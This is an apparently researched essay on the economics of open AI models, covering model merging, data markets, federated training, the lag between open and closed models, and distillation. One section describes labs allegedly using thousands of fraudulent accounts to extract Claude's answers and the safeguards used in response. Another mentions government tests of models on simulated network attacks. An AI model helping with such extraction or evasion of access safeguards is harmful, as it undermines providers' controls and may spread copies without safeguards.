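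Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. The researchers picked the best of several hundred models using the same questions that produced its score, so luck could explain much of a small gain, such as the 0.8 points in the Qwen 7B family, but not gains of more than ten points. Training on similar problems might explain some of those larger gains, because the mathematics problems come from GSM8K, a well-known set. Akiba and colleagues found that open mathematics models had trained on GSM8K's practice problems, which made those problems useless for judging the models. A derivative that does very well on such questions may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

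Users overlook the good models partly because they are poorly documented. The researchers identified 24 winners, one for each combination of model family and type of test. Nineteen came with no test results, and three had results only for unrelated tasks in Southeast Asian languages. Another had results for the programming language Fortran, but the test was in Python. The last was the study's most striking overlooked model, the Llama model that scored 96.0% in mathematics, and it came from the chip company Nvidia, one of the world's largest companies.

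Kahana and colleagues also designed a search method that needs fewer questions. It tests every model on the same few questions and keeps the best 100. It then tests those on more questions, discards the lower-scoring half, and repeats until one model is left. With an average of 50 questions per model, compared with 2,500 in the full test, it typically found one of the top three models in a family. For the 617 Llama models, this reduces the work from about 1.5 million answers to 31,000.

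The ability to test new combinations, which Weitzman saw as the limit on recombination, is therefore less of a constraint than it first appears, but it still matters. Asking each of Hugging Face's two million models fifty questions would produce 100 million answers, and someone with a different task would have to start again.

### Copies, improvements and the frontier

A line of derivatives improves cumulatively if each developer keeps the earlier gains and adds to them, as happened with the merged Japanese model. One group further trained Mistral 7B on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. Others fine-tuned the result, bringing the general Japanese score to 66.1, up from Mistral's 55.7, and the merge raised it to 70.5. The extra Japanese training required by far the most computation. Akiba and colleagues estimate that it could take more than 10,000 hours on a graphics chip, and the merge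 kept its benefits without repeating it.

A model that one person compresses and another repackages for different software has two generations of descendants, but neither is more capable than the original. Family trees and download counts therefore don't show whether models improved. Measuring improvement would require giving every generation the same tests and comparing each with the best model of similar size at the time. Kahana and colleagues ran the tests but did not trace improvement from one generation to the next. They found the best models scattered across the family trees, with no obvious path leading to them. The Qwen 7B family was an exception, since its best programming models descended from a version that Alibaba had already trained for programming.

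None of these experiments is known to have produced a general-purpose model better than the best available at the time, and most were not designed to. They mainly improved on a base model for particular uses, and some also put an existing ability into a smaller model. For example, the best Qwen 3B derivative scored 89.0% in mathematics with less than half the weights of the popular 7B model, which scored 89.7%. Gains like this make existing abilities cheaper to use and help them spread.

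Fine-tuning can in principle raise the frontier, and laboratories use further training to turn their base models into finished products. But laboratories usually start from a stronger base than outsiders do, and they have more chips and data. Outsiders have the best chance of overtaking the laboratories when they can start from an open-weight base that is already close to the frontier and have good training data that the laboratories lack.

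## What does pooling training data add?

Outsiders who want to overtake the laboratories need data that the laboratories lack, and hospitals, companies and archives hold plenty of it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, repeat an estimate that AI developers have used less than 0.01% of the world's data. Much of the rest, such as machine logs, is probably useless for training, so the figure doesn't show how much a pool could add. That depends on whether the new data differ from what developers already have and whether the owners will share them.

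### Why data are hard to price

Two laboratories can train on the same archive at the same time without using it up, so its owner can sell it many times. Some data lose value as they spread, though. For example, a set of exam questions stops being a good test once models have trained on it.

Arrow's paradox applies to data too, since buyers cannot judge a dataset without seeing it. Even after inspecting it, they may not know whether the seller had the right to sell it.

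A dataset's value also depends on what data the buyer already has. Suppose two hospitals each have 100,000 chest X-rays with diagnoses, and a developer with no X-rays would pay $10,000 for either set. If the hospitals treat similar patients, the two sets together might be worth only $11,000, so the second set would add just $1,000. If one hospital treats adults and the other children, the two sets together might be worth $20,000 or more, so no standard price per X-ray would suit both cases.

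Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish five units of exchange: a token, a single record such as one labelled X-ray, a dataset, a corpus made of many datasets, and a continuous stream such as a news feed. Buyers pay for them in several ways:

| How the buyer pays | What the buyer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By the item | Books, songs or minutes of video | $5,000 per HarperCollins book, half of it for the author |
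| By licence | Use of a collection for a fixed time | About $60 million a year from Google for Reddit's posts |
| For work on existing data | Labels, cleaning or checks | Scale AI's labelling service |
| By commission | New data made to order | Mercor's experts, who charge by the hour |
| With a free service | The right to train on what users write | A free chatbot that learns from its conversations |

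Public datasets cost nothing, which limits what sellers can charge for similar ones.

The reported sums vary in reliability. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 deals from 2020 to 2025. A few of the figures come from company filings, such as the publisher Wiley's $23 million for scientific content. Others come from the press, such as Mercor's annualized revenue of $450 million, which unnamed sources gave to TechCrunch. Much of that revenue presumably goes to Mercor's experts. The list also includes a company takeover and the entire annual revenue of a satellite firm, so adding up the figures would not give the size of the market.

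Most of these deals were private negotiations between one seller and one buyer. They show that laboratories will pay for data, but not that an open marketplace for data works.

### Twice the data, slightly less error

A common formula divides a language model's loss, its error in predicting new text, into three parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, E is the error that no model could avoid, the middle term is the error from too small a model, and the last term is the error from too little data. If β is 0.3, doubling the data removes about 19% of the last term, and halving that term takes about ten times as much data. An owner who adds 1% to a laboratory's data removes only 0.3% of that term. Few contributors would therefore make much difference through volume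 alone.

The formula assumes that every token is new, but developers can train on the same text repeatedly. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about four to ten passes, and the fall took more passes when each weight got more training. A laboratory can therefore put off buying more text for some time.

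Eventually, however, a fixed amount of text limits what extra computing power can do. Chai and Xiong estimate that with half a billion distinct tokens, the best model had 164 million weights and went through the text about five times. Any larger model or longer training made the loss worse. With a billion distinct tokens, the best model had 297 million weights. This is a good argument for pooling, because new data let developers benefit from more chips. But the models behind these estimates had at most 361 million weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

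A shortage of data may also hurt larger models more. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The penalty for having less text grew with model size, whereas the formula above implies it should stay the same.

Better training methods can partly replace new data. Xu and colleagues added training on text with some words hidden, which they estimate improved their models as much as having about 1.3 times the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated that, with no limit on computing power, several improvements together could match an ordinary method with about a fifth of the data. A laboratory with many chips may find this cheaper than negotiating with hundreds of data owners.

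### A second dataset like the first

In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed over 400 models with up to 7 billion weights. Additional data brought smaller and smaller gains when the training data contained many similar texts, and steadier gains when the texts were more varied.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that texts with the same meaning act more like exact copies as models become more capable. An English article and its French translation, for example, act like quite different texts for a small model because they share few words. A tenth newspaper archive about the same events would therefore add less to a large model than to a small one, but records of something no newspaper covers could still be valuable to both.

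However, variety does not make up for poor quality. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), small German-language models did better after 3.6 passes over 28 billion selected tokens than after one pass over 100 billion more varied ones. An open pool that accepts everything could be less useful for training than a well-chosen subset of it.

### Experts and practice problems

After initially training a model on huge amounts of text, developers train it on smaller amounts of more expensive material. They may pay a doctor or lawyer to write difficult questions with good answers. They also use training environments, which are programs that give a model tasks and check its attempts. For example, an environment might give the model lists of numbers to sort, then check the order. It can produce as many lists as anyone wants, so the shortage is of new kinds of tasks.

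In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such environments, in which the tasks get harder as the model improves. They used these environments to train a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already been trained heavily on reasoning, and its average score on six tests rose by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, while using more than three times as much computing. The new training changed both the variety of tasks and the way their difficulty was set, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. In a separate experiment, though, training on more environments improved results on 50 kinds of task left out of the training.

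Other experiments suggest that variety helps. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better at mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that more environments made three small models better at using tools. It also reports diminishing returns, but the evidence for this is weak. Going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second added only ten.

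A marketplace could help here, because an accountant and a chemist can each build tasks the other would not think of. It would have to compete with laboratories that commission such tasks directly, and with researchers like Zeng and colleagues, who built their 400 environments themselves and published the code.

### Federated learning keeps the records at home

Privacy law may prevent a hospital from handing over its records, even for payment. Federated learning lets the hospital help train a model without handing them over. A coordinator sends the same model to every hospital, and each trains it on its own records and sends back the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages the changes, sends out the updated model, and repeats the process many times.

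Suppose a hospital with 30,000 records raises one weight by 0.04, while another with 10,000 records lowers it by 0.04. If the coordinator averages the two changes in proportion to each hospital's number of records, the shared weight rises by 0.02.

Few developers train language models this way. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) write in *FlexOlmo* that keeping the participants in step takes a lot of resources and that the resulting models tend to be worse. Without compression, each hospital would have to send and receive about 14 gigabytes in every round for a model with 7 billion weights. The changes to the weights can also reveal something about the records. Participants can encrypt the changes or add random noise to them, but the noise tends to make the model less accurate.

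### FlexOlmo joins parts that owners train separately

Shi and colleagues, many of them at the Allen Institute for AI, designed FlexOlmo so that data owners would not have to coordinate their training. Each owner downloads the same public model and copies one component of every layer. The owner then trains the copies on private data and leaves the original model unchanged. Because every owner trains the copies to work with the same public model, copies from different owners can later work together.

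The owner also trains a short list of numbers that represents the subject of its data. In the finished model, a small router uses these lists to choose which parts process each token. If an owner withdraws, the others can delete its part without retraining the rest.

The researchers compared FlexOlmo with models trained on all the data together. They used public web text, mathematics, educational text and computer code:

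| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Trained together, same computing but half the data | 46.3 |
| Trained together, all the data but twice the computing | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that came from training on all the data together, and it did slightly better than joint training with the same amount of computing. It fell furthest behind in programming, where it scored 17.3, compared with 27.0 for the best joint model. The paper claims an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in its table give 30%. A larger version with eight datasets scored 52.4, against 42.4 for its public model, but the researchers did not compare it with joint training.

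The private data in these tests were stand-ins that the researchers could obtain themselves, including news articles, Reddit posts and academic papers. The tests therefore show that the method works, but not that owners of confidential data would take part. When the researchers tried to extract the mathematics documents from the finished model, they recovered 0.7% of those they tried, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. A textbook publisher might accept that risk, but a hospital probably would not. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend a training method that limits such leaks.

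Taking part also costs money. Training the public model on a trillion tokens took three days on 512 chips. Each owner then trained on 50 billion tokens, which at the same speed would take about 1,800 hours on one high-end chip. *FlexMoRE* (2026) could reduce this cost by letting owners train much smaller parts, similar to adapters.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on all the data. It again fell further behind in programming, scoring 49.9 compared with 59.6. Training the router also required a 5% sample of the instruction data from every subject, so owners would have to share at least a little of their data.

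Both methods require a base model whose weights every data owner can use. A laboratory with a closed model would have to give the owners its weights or find a secure way to train on their premises. Developers of open-weight models don't have this problem, so they might attract data that owners would never send to a laboratory. But the researchers have tried this only with models based on 7 billion weights, and the quality of the base model and the added data limits how good the result can be.

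### Open pools and private licences

Developers used to collect most of their text from the open web. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) reports that the number of websites blocking AI companies' web crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. Reddit restricted access to its posts in 2023 and licensed them to Google in 2024. Such restrictions favour developers who can pay for the text or who collected it earlier.

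The Common Pile is an attempt to build a large pool of text that anyone may use. It contains 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code, all in the public domain or under open licences. Kandpal and colleagues left out some large sources because people often repost copyrighted work there under a false licence.

Two models with 7 billion weights trained on the collection performed about as well as older models with similar training budgets, such as Llama 2 7B. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B did much better on most tests, but it was trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens, so the gap may not be due to the open licences.

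In a fairer comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on equal amounts of text from different collections. FineWeb, a collection of web pages without open licences, gave the best results on most tests. The Common Pile did best on scientific and academic knowledge but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because it contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies. It is also small by current standards, so the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Chai and Xiong's formula suggests that repeated text loses half its value after about ten passes at that length of training.

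Private licences give developers access to text that the Common Pile cannot include. Most of the licences that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list are non-exclusive, so the owner can sell the same text to others. They describe News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, as exclusive. But even Reddit's non-exclusive licence, at $60 million a year, costs more than a small developer could afford.

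An open pool therefore widens access far more. It gives a university the same text as a large laboratory, but this does not necessarily help the university catch up, since both can use it. An exclusive licence may improve the best model, but it keeps everyone else from using the text. A cheap licence open to all buyers would be more like the biological resource centres, which charged for their cells and still increased the research that built on them.

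Only seven of the 24 licensing deals pay the original creators, and most of the others pay a publisher or platform. Miller and Drexler expected a market to draw out new knowledge by paying the people who have it. A licence for old forum posts hardly tests that idea, because the posts already exist and their authors earn nothing. Commissioned work such as Mercor's is a better test, because it pays experts to write down knowledge they might otherwise not have shared.

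## Does sharing let others catch up with the leading laboratories?

An AI laboratory can't keep its progress entirely to itself. Its researchers publish papers and change jobs, and rivals can see what its models can do from the answers it sells. If this lets other developers catch up sooner, good models spread faster, but whether the best models also improve faster depends on how the leading laboratories react.

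### Three months, four months or seven

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the leading models on its capabilities index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was no better. In its first estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months, or about 7 points. For January to late May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

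In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release.

The four-month average can count an open model as level with a closed one even when the open model's score is lower. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model has to win only 5% of these comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag, since the frontier rises 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Six months is probably the better figure for a buyer who wants a model as good as the old leader.

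*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, separately estimates how far open models lag in hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not the best even when new.

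AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But AISI counts from one release date to another, while Epoch AI's average also includes the weeks after closed models have improved and before the next open model appears.

AISI also warns that its result doesn't show how quickly open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.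 A month earlier, it had reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

### Why the estimates differ

The size of the lag depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven months behind on its network attack test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on an index of general benchmarks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, though it trailed them by a wide margin in hacking.

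Training aimed at well-known benchmarks makes the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to score worse than closed ones on tests with private questions. Unreleased models also make the gap look smaller, because a laboratory may keep its best model for itself and Epoch AI can include only models with enough public test results.

Other choices make the gap look larger. AISI did not adjust its test software to get the best performance from each open model, and thinks it slightly underestimated these models as a result.

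Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by less than they used to. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

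### Weights and published methods

A developer who downloads an open-weight model gets most of the result of an expensive training run for free. The developer can immediately match that model's capabilities, but surpassing them takes new work.

Published methods help a newcomer less than published models do, because the newcomer still has to pay for training. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says many Chinese companies took only six months to get close to the best open models, and some began work on such models only after DeepSeek. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, an opinion piece, argues that open releases also help companies work with universities and hire researchers who want to publish.

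Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough for others to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team with only an outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked took less than seven months to build a program that scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several laboratories likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

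Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for a large shortage of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai) combined. Even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. The leader can also copy its followers, most easily when they publish. Sharing methods openly may therefore improve the best models a little without doing much to close the gap.

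### Learning from a better model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the questions and replies. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or training method. At each point in a reply, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. The developer can remove replies known to be wrong, which is easy in mathematics and much harder for legal advice.

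In the original version, the student learned from the teacher's own probabilities. If the teacher gave "cheap" a probability of 60% and "inexpensive" 35%, the student could learn from one example that both words fit. An API customer usually gets only the word the teacher produced, so the student learns less from each reply.

In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues doubted that training open models on the replies of closed ones could bring them close in ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and skill, though, the models improved little over their base models unless the training examples closely matched the test. Imitation had reproduced ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. The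 researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 together with several smaller students. It had trained them on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. At the $4 per million tokens in the online shop's example, that much text would cost only $16,000. Epoch AI compares R1 with the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

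| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion weights | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by trial and error, without R1's replies. That model scored only 47.0% on AIME, so the replies gave the student skills that a model of its size had trouble learning on its own.

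These results are compatible with the earlier doubts. The 2025 students started from better base models, and their examples included long worked solutions instead of short chat replies. Mathematics also suits the method, because a program can check the answers. But every student in the table did worse than its teacher, and the smallest lost most of its ability on the harder problems.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer match a model's broad abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. A distilled model can do well on the tests its developer targeted and badly elsewhere, particularly on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Good reasoning models also seem to need large-scale training by trial and error, which a developer has to do itself. Distillation would therefore bring a laboratory near the frontier, but the laboratory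 would need some improvement of its own to overtake the leader.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on its answers without permission. Anthropic called this technique, known as distillation, legitimate in itself, because laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected to competitors using Claude in violation of its terms, and warned that the copies could lack Claude's safeguards.

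By October, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives its figures for four of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
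| Zhipu | June and July | More than 3.4 million |

Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American work, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Google reported a rise in attempts to distil its models but named nobody, according to the same article. OpenAI also described DeepSeek's conduct to a committee of Congress, according to Just Security. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

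Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). Alibaba did not reply when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about an accusation Anthropic made in June. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, another of the seven companies, as saying that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). When American officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

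Outsiders can't verify the accusations, because neither the accusers' account records nor the accused companies' training data are public. Similar answers from two models do not prove that one was trained on the other's output. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for the limits on chip exports to China that it has long supported. But Anthropic describes several kinds of evidence, including account details that it says match particular researchers, so the claim that these companies used Claude heavily seems plausible.

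Even accurate counts would not show how much the Chinese models gained. Epoch AI repeats an estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train other models on R1's answers. Lambert says that much text could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But to measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and none of the companies has published such a comparison.

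If distillation accounts for much of the followers' speed, their lag should grow when they can collect fewer answers from leading models. Anthropic's new safeguards might provide an indirect test. Anthropic claims they cut the data taken from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. However, unnamed sources say that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead. If so, the safeguards changed which model the two companies learned from but still left them plenty of data.

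### Training a model on scattered computers

Most groups that want to catch up also lack chips, and some have tried to pool the ones they have over the internet. When a laboratory trains a model in one building, each chip works on a different piece of text, and the chips combine their changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, one set of changes takes up about 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over an internet connection of one gigabit per second. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, the chips spend nearly all their time waiting.

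In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, a form of federated learning in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites train for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so communication adds only about 3% to the training time. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, but in experiments the averaged model was nearly as good as one trained in the usual way.

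Prime Intellect, an American company, used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on computers in several countries. In 2026, participants in the Bittensor network trained a larger model, Covenant-72B. A common estimate of the computing used for training is six operations for each weight and token. The table applies it to these two runs and gives Epoch AI's estimates for two models from single developers:

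| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1/1,100 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/140 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | | | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/7 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | | | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

Covenant-72B's developers reported results close to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Llama 2 70B scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, 37 points below GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and newer models have since passed GPT-5, so the distance from the frontier is probably greater.

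In a separate assessment in late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier runs. The computing used by internet runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, and growing twentyfold is much harder from a hundred thousand chips than from a hundred.

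Training by trial and error may suit scattered computers better, because each one can generate and check attempts by itself. Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that improved only modestly on the open model it started from. So far, pooled training has mainly shown that groups without a data centre can train a respectable model.

### Bostrom's two time scales

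In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how sharing would affect the leading laboratories. He distinguished openness about code, research and data from openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals because he expected their effects to differ.

He thought more openness would mostly be good in the short run. Once a program exists, letting more people use it costs little, and other researchers can build on it. Copying could weaken the incentive to do research, but companies have other reasons to publish. They attract scientists who want recognition, become better at using other people's discoveries, and sell products that benefit from the research. He thought openness would probably speed up AI on balance.

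When considering the long run, Bostrom was more concerned about the gap between the leader and its rivals. A smaller lead makes it less likely that one group will control advanced AI alone, but it also leaves the leader less time for safety. A laboratory six months ahead can spend four months testing a dangerous system and still be first, but one three months ahead cannot. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and was much less sure about openness in code and research. He added that faster progress would benefit people alive today, while someone who cares mainly about future generations might accept a delay to reduce the risk.

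Bostrom treated openness largely as a choice developers make. Distillation makes it partly a consequence of selling access, because even if a laboratory publishes nothing, its rivals may be training their own models on its models' outputs.

### Does copying discourage the leaders or hurry them?

Arrow's argument suggests that fast copying discourages invention. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a new model and earns $300 million a month from it until rivals match it and competition removes the profit. If rivals take four months, the laboratory earns $1.2 billion, which more than covers the cost. If they take three months, it earns $900 million, so it would do better to wait and copy someone else.

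Profits do not disappear so suddenly in practice. In 2025, many buyers kept paying for closed models when cheaper open ones scored better, but their loyalty may be weakening. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive".

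So far there is little sign that copying has reduced investment at the frontier. The computing power used to train frontier models has kept growing rapidly, even though open models have recently followed within months. This is weak evidence, because investment might have grown even faster without copying, and investors may be seeking long-term returns rather than profit next year.

The opposite claim is that a close rival makes the leader work harder, because only a better model lets it keep charging more. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found some support for this in *Competition and Innovation*. Among British firms, patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They attributed the rise to firms that were level with each other innovating to get ahead, and the fall to firms that were far behind giving up when competition left them too little to gain. Hashmi (2013) repeated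 the study with American firms and found a slightly negative relationship, so the result may not apply everywhere.

The evidence from the AI industry is mostly anecdotal. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini a few days later. But a laboratory can release a finished model early without developing it any faster. Progress at the frontier had also sped up nine months before R1 appeared, so R1 cannot have caused that acceleration.

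There is better evidence that copying makes leaders restrict access. In June 2026, Anthropic began to answer suspected distillation requests to Claude Fable 5 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and to show users when it did so. It apologised because its earlier safeguards had changed some answers without users' knowledge (WinBuzzer, 2026). Such safeguards can also affect honest researchers whose questions look suspicious. A laboratory could go further and sell its best model only to customers it trusts, or use the model in its own research for months before selling it to anyone. Its rivals would then catch up more slowly, and a marketplace open to anyone would have only older models to sell.

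## Who controls the platforms through which models are shared and sold?

A laboratory that sells its best model only to customers it trusts decides who can use that model, however many marketplaces exist. The companies that make the chips, own the computers or run the site where developers find models have similar power. Millions of people could therefore use models from hundreds of developers while a few companies set the terms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts the industry into layers such as capital, hardware, infrastructure, data and models, and strong competition in one layer is poor evidence of competition in another.

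### How many developers can the market support?

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the cost of a model into three parts. Training the base model is a large fixed cost, the same whether the model has one customer or 100 million. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each new use. Running the finished model costs fairly little per answer.

Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10 a year. A developer with 10 million customers has to earn $110 from each to cover its costs in the first year, while one with 100 million has to earn only $20. The same model can also serve lawyers, programmers and travel agents, so a large developer can spread the training cost over even more customers.

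The fixed cost is also growing quickly. If customers' payments leave developers $20 billion a year for training, and a competitive model costs $2 billion, the market can support ten equal developers. If the cost then rises 3.5 times, in line with Epoch AI's trend, while the money for training only doubles, it can support five. Korinek and Vipra see the rising cost as a growing force towards monopoly. But they also expect the market to grow as models improve, and are unsure whether costs or profits will grow faster.

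AI has been compared with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years before a few survivors took most of the profit. Both markets have large fixed costs and customers who are slow to switch. Network effects are weaker for models, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. They are probably stronger for a model repository, where developers and users attract each other, although a developer can easily upload the same weights to a second site.

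They also worry that the leading laboratory might pull further and further ahead, because it can use its better models to develop the next ones faster. General-purpose AI could then arrive sooner and under the control of fewer organizations, even without a marketplace.

When Korinek and Vipra wrote, the gap between laboratories was not widening in this way. GPT-4 had been well ahead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original version on a popular leaderboard. xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Customers' spending was much more concentrated. At the end of 2023, 69% of it went to ChatGPT and the Microsoft products that ran on OpenAI's models.

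A large market share alone doesn't prove that a company can keep competitors out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites Shapiro's argument that a company may have a large share just because it is efficient. It matters more whether customers could leave if the company raised its prices or changed its terms.

### Renting computers from a competitor

Customers have fewer alternatives for chips than for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. The estimate leaves out other kinds of AI chip, such as those Google designs for itself, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing was lower. Reuters reported in October 2026 (via NDTV) that Nvidia still had the largest share of the AI chip market, although AMD and Google, which works with Broadcom, were challenging it.

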